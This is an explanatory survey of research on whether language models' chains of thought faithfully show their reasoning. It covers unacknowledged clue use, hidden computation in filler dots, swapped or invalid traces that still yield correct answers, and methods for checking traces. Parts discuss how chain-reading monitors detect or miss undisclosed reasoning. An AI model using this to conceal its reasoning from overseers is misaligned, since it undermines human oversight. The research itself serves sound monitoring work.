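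METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue in its chain, while the relaxed one required only that the chain show every major step in working the clue out. If the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and could then add 7 to get 23, which would fail the strict standard but pass the relaxed one.

When a clue required a chain, the models almost always wrote out their steps. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three where a model plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and those may have been labelling errors. Under the strict standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues, because they didn't always say where their steps came from.

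METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and had it classify whether the model had used a clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on trivial clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the chain contains no real solution. An invented argument for one of four options would be harder to spot. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

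These results come from a somewhat artificial setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a special prompt to make the models use them. METR was concerned that such prompts might also make models mention the clues more often.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that chains are useful but imperfect evidence, and that reading them should supplement other safety methods. When a model needs the chain to reach its answer, some of the reasoning must appear there, but other relevant reasoning may not. Arcuschin and colleagues consider chains better for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that it is right.

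### A long loop with the answer in a comment

If a model traces the small program from the first section on a list of 1,000 numbers by following the code, it almost certainly has to write down the running totals and use them. METR's results suggest that its steps would be visible, although METR tested mathematics problems, not code tracing.

Suppose the code also contains a comment giving the output as 3. The model can copy the 3 without writing any steps, even though the loop is as long as before. Whether it needs written steps therefore depends on the difficulty of the method it uses, not the difficulty of the task. This could explain why the Anthropic researchers found less disclosure on harder questions, which at first seems to contradict the argument from necessity. The hints were just as easy to use on those questions.

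A model can need its written steps even when they are invalid. If it misreads the program and adds up all 1,000 numbers, it needs its written totals just as much as a model that reads the program correctly. Each false total leads to the next, so the steps play a causal role and may faithfully record what the model did. In tests by Sun and colleagues, QwQ-32B needed its usual long chain to trace programs well, but even with that chain, more than one trace in eight contained an error.

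In longer runs, a model needs written steps more and has more chances to get one wrong. Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers and counted confused reasoning as legible if a person could follow it, so the high scores they report don't measure how often such errors happen.

An interpreter can find these errors, but it is harder to detect when the model relies on a comment it doesn't mention. If the comment is correct, the model can write a flawless trace and still take its output from the comment.

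## Must the steps make sense to be useful?

A chain of thought might help a model even if its words mean nothing to a reader. To test how much the meaning matters, researchers have replaced the chains in a model's training data with dots or with chains from different problems, or scrambled them. If the model still does well after this training, it didn't need the meaning they removed.

### Dots in place of reasoning

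Wei et al. and Lanham et al. found that rows of dots gave little or no benefit to the models they prompted. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use dots on some tasks.

The main task was 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The model can solve this in writing by adding up every pair and then looking for a third string that brings every position to zero. For example, 22 and 13 give 35, and adding 75 makes both sums 10.

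No pair's sum depends on another pair's, so the network can use the dots to compute all the sums at once. In the method Pfau and colleagues describe, the network stores one pair's sum in the activations at each dot, checks in the next layer whether a third string completes it, and checks at the final token whether any dot has a match.

On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a model with 34 million parameters got 100% right with filler dots, but only 66%, close to guessing, without them. In a second task, the digits in the list had been changed, and the model had to count pairs that add up to zero. It was shown how the digits had changed only at the end of the list. It scored 93.6% with filler dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

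Models needed very specific training to learn to use the dots. Half of the 3SUM examples contained dots, and half contained the written pair sums. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without them. Models trained on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to learn to use dots in eight runs out of nine.

Dots also can't do everything a chain of thought can. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't record an intermediate result as a written total does. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* therefore argues that dots add only parallel computation. In terms of the theory of serial steps, a model with dots stays within TC0. It could use them to compare many pairs of numbers at once, but not to follow an arbitrarily long loop.

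Recent large models benefit from filler without special training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without a chain of thought. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect on small systems of equations, where dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

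In a shortened example of the problems Brauer and colleagues used, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. The researchers could read values like these from the activations at the dots. When they replaced those activations with ones from a problem with a different middle value, the model changed its answer 35% of the time but gave the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. The values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more tokens. In a written chain, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

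### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied traces that look like sensible work but may have nothing to do with the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the resulting path.

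The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left, which here is the number of columns plus the number of rows to the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3. The trace has a "create" entry when A* adds a cell to the list and a "close" entry when it explores that cell.

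A program can check such a trace by replaying it. The checker that Valmeekam and colleagues wrote rejects a trace that enters a wall, explores a cell that isn't on the list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found.

A model trained on 500,000 correct traces found a path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. In a separate experiment with less training data, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% when the search was about as long as those in training to 51.8% for the longest searches tested. The model solved only 16.2% of the mazes that required those longest searches.

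The researchers then replaced each training maze's trace with one from another maze but kept the correct path. The resulting model produced no valid traces but solved 83.3% of the mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. On a second type of maze, with randomly scattered walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

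Accuracy dipped when only some of the traces were from the wrong maze. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible explanation is that when all the traces are irrelevant, a model might learn to ignore their content and use the extra tokens for hidden computation, as with dots, but with a mixture it couldn't learn a single way to treat them. The study didn't look inside the networks to test this.

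Further training that rewarded correct paths didn't reliably improve the traces. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with scattered walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the first type of maze, that share stayed at about 98%.

### Checking a word problem step by step

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems that Ye and colleagues introduced. In one problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The problem also includes the number of walruses in an estuary, which is irrelevant. All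 arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 22.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 | 14 |

The program that generates a problem also records which quantities are needed to calculate each of the others. A checker uses this record to test whether the trace defines every name before using it, each step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step defines the quantity in the question.

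If the fourth step added manatees per marsh, instead of salivary glands per manatee, to the ilea, the sum would still be 21 + 18 and the answer would still be 14. The arithmetic would be correct, but the checker would reject the step because adding manatees to ilea doesn't give the number of organs.

The checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. One trace passed even though it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, which gave a wrong answer.

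The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. They then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with an invalid trace. Of these traces, 384 (just over half) passed all the syntax and arithmetic checks and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Most of the others contained something the checker couldn't parse, such as a symbol the model had never defined, and none failed because of an arithmetic mistake.

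In 377 cases, the problem was a step that used the wrong quantity, but the final answer was usually still correct by coincidence. In 234 of these cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step had the same value as the right one, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

The problems' design makes such coincidences common, because there are only 23 possible values and a zero anywhere in a series of multiplications makes the product zero. Invalid traces would probably lead to correct answers less often in ordinary arithmetic. The small program's false trace, similarly, ends in the right output only because of the final remainder. The increase from 0.5% to 31.6% is therefore more informative than the final figure, which barely changed when the amount of training doubled.

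### Swapped and shuffled word problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. Some models learned from traces that belonged to other problems, and others from traces in which the tokens of the first part were shuffled and the rest was intact. The latter learned to write shuffled tokens followed by normal steps, so none of their traces were valid.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
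|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on other problems' traces were close to guessing on the longer problems, since a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Their 82% on familiar problems came mostly from short ones. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten.

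Irrelevant traces helped in the mazes but not on familiar word problems, where the model with no trace did better. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differed in layout but not in size, whereas longer word problems need more serial steps. That fits the theory and explains the failure on long problems, but it doesn't explain why irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on familiar mazes and slightly lowered it on familiar word problems. One possible reason is that the maze traces ran to thousands of tokens, which left much more room for hidden computation.

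Shuffling the first 10% of sentences did not hurt performance. Because the researchers shuffled whole sentences, this affected 21% of the tokens on average, compared with 29% in the 30% setting. The result is less surprising given that the early steps in a trace are often easy, such as copying a given number, and a network can probably do a few of them without writing them down. All the later steps are still there. The checker counts such a trace as completely invalid, even though it can contain most of a correct derivation.

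With 30% shuffled, the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy on problems with 15 operations and about half on those with 20. It still did much better at both lengths than the model with no trace. A damaged trace can therefore be useful, but its usefulness depends heavily on how much of it remains readable. Small differences in the table mean little, because a second model trained on valid traces scored 47.3% at 23 operations, while the first scored 58.0%.

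### Do short traces show planning?

Ye and colleagues observed that models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. The traces used to train those models also had no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, and the model then computed nearly all the unnecessary quantities too. It did worse than the standard model on problems with 15 operations, but at 23 operations it scored 68.7%, higher than either of the models trained on short traces.

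They also changed which quantity each problem asked for and left the rest of the text the same. For example, if the question about the marsh asked only for the number of salivary glands, the model would no longer need the number of organs. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps worked towards answering the original question.

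When the question changed, more than 90% of the traces with correct answers still contained nothing unnecessary, so Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that the traces stop being minimal is too strong. The models usually adapted to the new question but sometimes continued with a habit from training.

### Should people call the text thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop describing chains of thought as reasoning or thinking. They accept that the text makes answers more accurate, but they object to the assumption that a user can read it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. They think any readable meaning may be an accident of training on human writing, and may disappear with more training that rewards only answers. Some of them also worked on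 the maze and word-problem studies.

One example Kambhampati and colleagues use is the "aha" moment that DeepSeek reported in R1's chains. A person might say "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but they argue that the model's next forward pass differs only in having one more token in its input. This argument leaves out what may have happened before the model wrote the word. Such remarks can be empty, but one led to a real correction in the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied.

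They also dispute the idea that a longer chain means harder thinking. A model trained on complicated mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls around the start and goal, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. They worry that chains of thought create false trust. In a study by some of the same researchers, people who saw a chain of thought or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

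As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model learns to add text to its prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | prompt + added text) > P(correct answer | prompt)

They call this idea speculative, and it doesn't rule out much, since a valid derivation can satisfy the inequality just as well as a row of dots. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model, which had just solved a famous geometry problem, reasons as a human would. A correct proof can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree the models produce correct answers.

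The comparison with mumbling fits the maze results better than the word problems. If the words barely mattered, traces from other problems should have worked about as well as valid ones at 20 operations, but they gave 16.5% instead of 83.3%. The maze and word-problem models were also small, and the researchers trained each from scratch on one kind of problem in a rigid format. The results show that a model can learn to write irrelevant traces, but they don't establish that ordinary models' answers are independent of the content of their chains.

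An invalid trace doesn't prove that the network did no useful computation. The network may have computed the right value in its activations and written the wrong name, or it may have used a trace that was mostly right. Puduppully and colleagues make this point themselves and say they didn't measure faithfulness.

### Large models and ordinary language

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. They wrote the search traces in structured English and trained the model further on one type of maze. The table shows its accuracy on that type and two others.

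| Further training on | Familiar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Traces from other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since training on swapped, irrelevant traces brought a large gain over the original model's 1.3%. But training on paths alone brought at least as large a gain on all three types, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces did help a lot on mazes with long corridors. This is evidence against extending the most striking result to models that already know ordinary language.

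Other work on such models also supports the idea that steps needn't be right. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models did better at question answering after training on incorrect steps with correct answers than after training on correct steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written chains that ended in a wrong answer could improve reasoning more than training on correct solutions written by people. This is weaker evidence, because a chain that ends in a wrong answer can still have mostly correct steps.

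Training on damaged chains is also different from putting them in a prompt. According to Puduppully and colleagues, a 2023 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues found that worked examples with wrong steps kept most of the benefit of correct ones if the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. The examples may mainly show the model what kind of text to write, and the steps it then writes for the new problem may still need to be correct.

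Experiments that edit a model's own chain, such as the one in which Scalena and colleagues changed the numbers, suggest that the steps often must make sense to be useful. But the results with dots show that large models can do some work unrelated to the visible text. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, might not apply to the newest systems.

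None of these experiments used code traces, but the word problems are similar because each value depends on earlier ones. If a model traces the small program on 1,000 numbers, a garbled first row would probably do little harm, since the model could work out the first total without it. Replacing the whole trace with dots or with the totals from another list would probably make the model fail.

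## What makes a model's written trace more dependable?

Researchers have tried four main ways to make written traces more dependable: imposing a stricter format on the steps, training models on recordings of real program runs, using such recordings to reward correct steps or write better training texts, and having an interpreter run the program. These methods aim mostly at validity, though CoT Gradient, the training method from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, aimed to make the answer depend more on the chain.

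| Remedy | Are more steps valid? | Does the answer depend on the steps? | Do the steps describe the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter format | Unknown, but errors are easier to locate | Little evidence | Some evidence about which inputs a step uses |
| Training on recorded runs | Probably, since outputs improve a lot | Some evidence | No evidence |
| Rewards for correct states | Yes | Mixed evidence | No evidence |
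| Training on runs retold in prose | Yes for the training texts, unknown for the model's own steps | No evidence | No evidence |
| Running code in an interpreter | Yes, for every line it runs | Yes, if the answer comes from the run | Yes for the run, no for the writing of the program |

### Named steps with stated inputs

An ordinary chain of thought can take almost any form, so it is hard to check automatically. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, proposed Program Trace Prompting, which makes the model write its chain as a series of function calls. One task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", a correct trace looks roughly like this:

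```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')       -> 'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown')  -> 'NFL football and rugby'
consistent_sports('soccer', 'NFL football and rugby')  -> False
```

The prompt describes each function and includes a few example traces, but no code. A function like `sport_for` would be very hard to write in Python because it needs general knowledge. The model imitates the examples to write a trace for the new question.

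On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks, an Anthropic model from 2024 averaged 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with ordinary chains. With the format, it did significantly better on three tasks and worse on two. Many smaller models did worse with the format, and one fell from 43.8% to 31.0% on six selected tasks. Cohen and Cohen didn't measure how often the steps in ordinary chains were right, so the study doesn't show that the format makes steps more valid.

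It does make errors easier to locate. Cohen and Cohen examined the traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 78% of them, they found a local error, where a step gave the wrong output for its inputs, for example if `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returned "rugby". The other 22% had non-local errors, where each step looked right by itself but the model had chosen the wrong steps or passed on the wrong values. For example, a model might correctly find that Cazorla plays soccer, then call `consistent_sports` with "rugby" and get True. The equivalent in the small program would be to correctly compare the 4 with an old total of 3 instead of 8.

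More than 80% of the non-local errors came from three of the 23 tasks. These errors tended to occur in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot between questions, though the two tasks with the most varied sequences had none. The number of steps made almost no difference.

A named step also implies that its output depends only on its stated inputs. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if this is true. To test this, they had the model carry out one step without the earlier steps of the trace. They then put the result back into the trace and let the model finish. If the step was modular, the finished traces should resemble the originals.

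They first tried this on a step they had deliberately broken by removing the first input from `consistent_sports`, so that it received only one of the two sports it had to compare. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model could still read the other sport earlier in the trace. When they made the model carry out the broken step separately, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time. Checking only final answers would have missed this problem, because accuracy on the whole task was still 97.4%. The model often recovered by adding a second `consistent_sports` call and getting that one right.

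Among 25 ordinary steps from 12 language tasks, only three showed a significant change, and one of those changes may have come from restarting the trace. Results for steps in algorithmic tasks were less clear, but the step that handled "not" in Boolean expressions did depend on more than its stated inputs. Of these remedies, this one comes closest to testing faithfulness. A modular step can still be unfaithful, because the network may get from the input to the output in a way the trace doesn't describe.

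### Training on recorded runs

Meta's Code World Model, or CWM, has 32 billion parameters and learned partly from recordings of real Python runs. According to *CWM* (2025), the recordings covered more than 120 million functions. Each step in a recording gives the values of the local variables and then the line of code about to run. For the small program and the list [3, 5, 4, 9], the trace would begin like this, with two dots for a value that hasn't changed:

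| State before the line runs | Line of code |
|---|---|
| numbers: [3, 5, 4, 9] | `def f(numbers):` |
| numbers: .. | `total = 0` |
| numbers: .., total: 0 | `for x in numbers:` |
| numbers: .., total: .., x: 3 | `if x > total:` |
| numbers: .., total: .., x: .. | `total = total + x` |
| numbers: .., total: 3, x: .. | `for x in numbers:` |

When CWM traces a program, it has to write both columns.

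Meta tested the recordings on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding them to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. It barely changed the scores for fixing bugs in existing projects, which were 18.6% without the recordings and 18.4% with them.

In CWM's own traces for CRUXEval, about 97% of the states and 97% of the code lines exactly matched the real run, and 88% of the outputs were right. Meta doesn't report how many traces were right from beginning to end, or how many right outputs followed a wrong state.

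CWM can also reason in ordinary prose, and this gave better results on CRUXEval:

| How the model reached its answer | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Average length (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% | 497 tokens |
| Prose reasoning | 83.3% | 94.3% | 1,164 tokens |

The final model got about 94% right with prose and 88% with full traces, but the prose was more than twice as long, and an interpreter can't check it line by line. Before reinforcement learning, the traces scored higher. This suggests that prose did better in the final model because Meta gave it a lot of extra practice at reasoning in prose, not because prose is inherently better for following code. Prose may also help because it lets the model go back and check a step, which the trace format doesn't allow.

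### Strings and miscopied commands

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where CWM's traces fail. Rahmani measured 85.0% on CRUXEval, three points less than Meta had reported for full traces, a difference of about 24 of the 800 problems. About six of Rahmani's failures were traces that reached the 8,000-token limit before finishing. The prompts may explain the rest. Meta's prompt used only the trace format, while Rahmani added written instructions, called each function from a second function named `main()`, and had the model copy its result into a separate answer. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

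CWM's wrong outputs were disproportionately strings (pieces of text). Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the failures, not counting unfinished traces. On HumanEval, they made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the failures. CWM often misapplied common string operations, such as splitting at a separator or removing characters from the end.

To separate data type from program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another without adding loops or branches around them. CWM carried out the individual string functions with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The last column shows the accuracy expected from that average if errors were independent.

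| Nested string operations | Right outputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

CWM got everything right with five nested operations on other types of data, such as numbers, lists and Boolean values. But there were only ten examples of each type, and some of the string functions may be harder to combine. Several of them add text, so each operation can give the next one a longer string to handle.

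Rahmani suspects tokenisation, the way the model's input is divided into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but in the string `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, and the token for `-.` doesn't appear. A model asked to split the string at `-.` therefore can't just look for a matching token. This explanation is plausible, but Rahmani didn't test it by changing how a model divides text.

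Rahmani rewrote the programs that CWM had failed, storing intermediate results in extra variables and replacing some string operations with loops over single characters. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but with five nested string operations it rose only from 25% to 28%. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit, because Rahmani didn't rewrite the programs that CWM had already got right and so couldn't see whether the changes would cause new failures. Splitting up operations also makes traces longer, and nearly half of the failures on HumanEval were already traces that ran out of tokens.

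Long runs failed for a different reason. Rahmani used programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, much like the task with five objects and a list of swaps. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually updated the variables correctly, but at some point it miscopied the next command from the program, and from then on it correctly traced the altered program instead of the original.

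When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step and left CWM to write only the state, it still had 90% accuracy after 128 steps. If errors were independent, that would mean getting about 99.9% of the individual updates right. (The paper concludes that this works for hundreds of steps, but 128 was the longest run tested.)

This experiment also gives some evidence of causal use. Changing the commands in the text changed whether the later states were right, so CWM must have been using the commands it had written. The experiment doesn't show how the network calculated each new state. It also suggests an easy improvement for programs without branches or loops, where a simple script could supply the next line. In a program with branches, the next line depends on values the model has written, so a wrong value could still lead to the wrong next line.

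### A reward for every correct state

In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct steps as well as correct outputs, to discourage right answers with false steps. A language model first added `print` statements to each program to display important variables. The model in training then had to predict what each statement would print, with some reasoning before each prediction, and give the final output. Running the program showed which predictions were right.

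For each program, the model made five attempts. A state earned more credit if it was right when the same state was wrong in other attempts. It also earned a bonus based on what came after it:

bonus = r × (1 + average r of the later states)

Here r is 1 for a correct state and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a trace has four states and only the third is wrong. The first state is followed by two correct states and one wrong one, so its bonus is 1 × (1 + 2/3), or about 1.67. The third is wrong, so its bonus is 0. The last has no later states, so its bonus is 1. The bonus is meant to favour steps that lead to further correct steps.

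The table compares models with 7 billion parameters on CRUXEval. CodeReasoner is an earlier model that got rewards only for its final answers.

| Model | Intermediate states right | Outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (the starting point) | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Trained like StepCodeReasoner, but with rewards only for outputs | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

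Rewarding the states therefore made them considerably more valid. The effect on outputs is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 88.0% instead of 84.5% for the third model. Answers were moderately longer, at about 470 tokens each compared with 310 for CodeReasoner.

Wang and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates right answers that come from flawed reasoning, but one of their own examples contradicts this. In it, a program had to join several pieces of text. The model wrote the wrong value for two of the pieces and for the joined result, then gave the correct output, which therefore can't have come from the result it had just written. The trace still earned 1.48 points out of 2, because the correct output alone was worth 1 and the reward didn't require it to agree with the steps. A trace whose false steps led consistently to a false answer earned only 0.48.

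The rewards also don't cover what happens inside loops, because printing every value there would make the traces too long. In the small program, the added statements would show only the value of `total` after the loop, 16, and the return value, 1. A model could get both right without writing the 3, the 8 and the 7.

An interpreter is still much more reliable than a language model at checking intermediate states. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether such states were correct, it was right only 72.6% of the time.

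### Traces retold in prose

Recorded program runs are accurate, but they look very different from the text models usually write. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) had a language model rewrite about 15,000 of these records as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B on the results and tested it on general problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science.

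| Training texts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Raw recordings | 36.4% |
| Chains written by a language model without a recording | 56.9% |
| Recordings retold in prose | 58.5% |

Training on the raw recordings badly hurt performance, cutting accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 59.5% to 3.1%. This is consistent with Meta's results, because Meta trained CWM on its recordings alongside a huge amount of other text and measured their benefit mainly on questions about code. After training on the retold recordings, Qwen3-4B also wrote about 20% fewer tokens than before, and the larger Qwen3-8B about 30% fewer.

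Jung and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check 200 samples of the training texts for mistakes. It marked the intermediate steps as correct in 91.5% of the retold recordings and 73.0% of the chains written without a recording. So even a model given the right values sometimes introduced errors when retelling them. These percentages describe only the training texts, and the study doesn't report how many of the trained model's own steps were valid.

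Meta has used the same idea on a much larger scale in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models on about 80 million retold runs, keeping only those that ended with the right output. On CRUXEval, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 37.5% to 68.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 75.5%. Further reinforcement learning on output prediction narrowed the advantage. On solutions to one set of contest problems, the 7B model then scored 79.7% with earlier training on the retold runs and 75.7% without it. The team rewarded and scored only the final outputs, so the steps could have been wrong more often than these results suggest.

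They also had a model use its predictions to check its own programs. A version of CWM wrote a program to solve a contest problem, predicted what the program would print for the sample inputs, and revised it if the predictions didn't match the expected results. It solved 63.2% of the problems in one set, compared with 65.3% when it used real runs instead of predictions and 60.8% for a version trained only to write solutions. Maimon and colleagues found that models struggled most with demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, which an interpreter does easily.

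### Handing the run to an interpreter

A model that can use an interpreter doesn't have to simulate one. In Program of Thoughts, a method from 2022, the model writes a program instead of a chain of thought, and Python runs it. For Roger's tennis balls, the program sets `num_balls` to 5, adds 2 * 3, and returns 11. The model decides what to calculate but does none of the arithmetic. (The calculator-style aid that repaired 58% of the computation errors in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues did the same for single steps.)

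Some steps can't be written as code that runs. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the model call functions that don't exist, such as `is_fruit`. Python runs the program line by line, and when it can't run a line, the language model writes the resulting program state and Python continues from there. With an OpenAI model of the time, this method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, 12 percentage points more than ordinary chains of thought.

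Lyu and colleagues called a related method from 2023 "Faithful Chain-of-Thought". A language model first translates the question into a program or another formal language, and a solver then works out the answer. The name fits the second stage, because the solver gets the answer from the program and anyone who reads the program can see how. Of these remedies, this one gives the strongest guarantee that the written steps produce the answer, since changing a line that matters changes the answer. But the program doesn't show why the model wrote those lines and not others.

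An interpreter guarantees that a program runs correctly, but the program may still be the wrong one for the problem. If PaLM had written `pieces = 4 * 6` for the problem about cutting a wire, Python would have returned the same wrong answer, 24. An example in *Chain of Code* asks how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The answer given is 7, which leaves out the pepper, though a botanist would count it and get 8. Python can add up either list correctly, but it can't determine whether the question means "fruit" to include peppers.

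The same limit applies to code tracing. If a user supplies a complete program and its input, the best way to find the output is to run the program, and a recording of the run is a better trace than anything a model could write. But Maimon and colleagues point out that a program may be incomplete, depend on software that is hard to install, or take hours to finish. A single run also can't answer the many questions about code that concern every possible input.

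### Checking the argument instead of running the code

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, studied questions of this broader kind, such as whether two pieces of code always do the same thing. An AI agent first answered in prose. A language model then translated the agent's claims into formal statements, for example that the value of one variable flows into another at a certain line. A logic program tested whether the conclusion followed from those statements.

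In the first experiment, the agent explained 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. It explained each bug five times, and the researchers judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be valid. The logic program confirmed only 18 of these at first, because the translation often left out necessary statements. Repeating the translation five times and combining the results raised this to 36, with at least one for 13 of the 20 bugs. The logic program never confirmed an invalid explanation, so its confirmations were trustworthy, but it failed to confirm most of the valid explanations.

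The second experiment had 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The agent was wrong on eight, and the check caught six of those mistakes. In one case, the agent missed that swapping two conditions in a loop affected whether the program could read past the end of a string.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. In all six cases, the agent had wrongly called the two pieces of code equivalent. The check reported a difference in 17 of the 20 pairs, including five that were equivalent. A check that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six mistakes, although it would also have rejected the three pairs that the actual check correctly accepted.

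Sistla and colleagues left checking the agent's claims against the code to future work, so their method can confirm that an argument is logically valid even if it starts from a false claim. Suppose a model claims that `total` is 12 after the third number in the small program, when it is really 7. Since 9 is not greater than 12, the model subtracts 1 to get 11 and concludes that the output is 1. That conclusion follows from the claim and is even correct, so someone would have to compare the 12 with a real run to catch the mistake.
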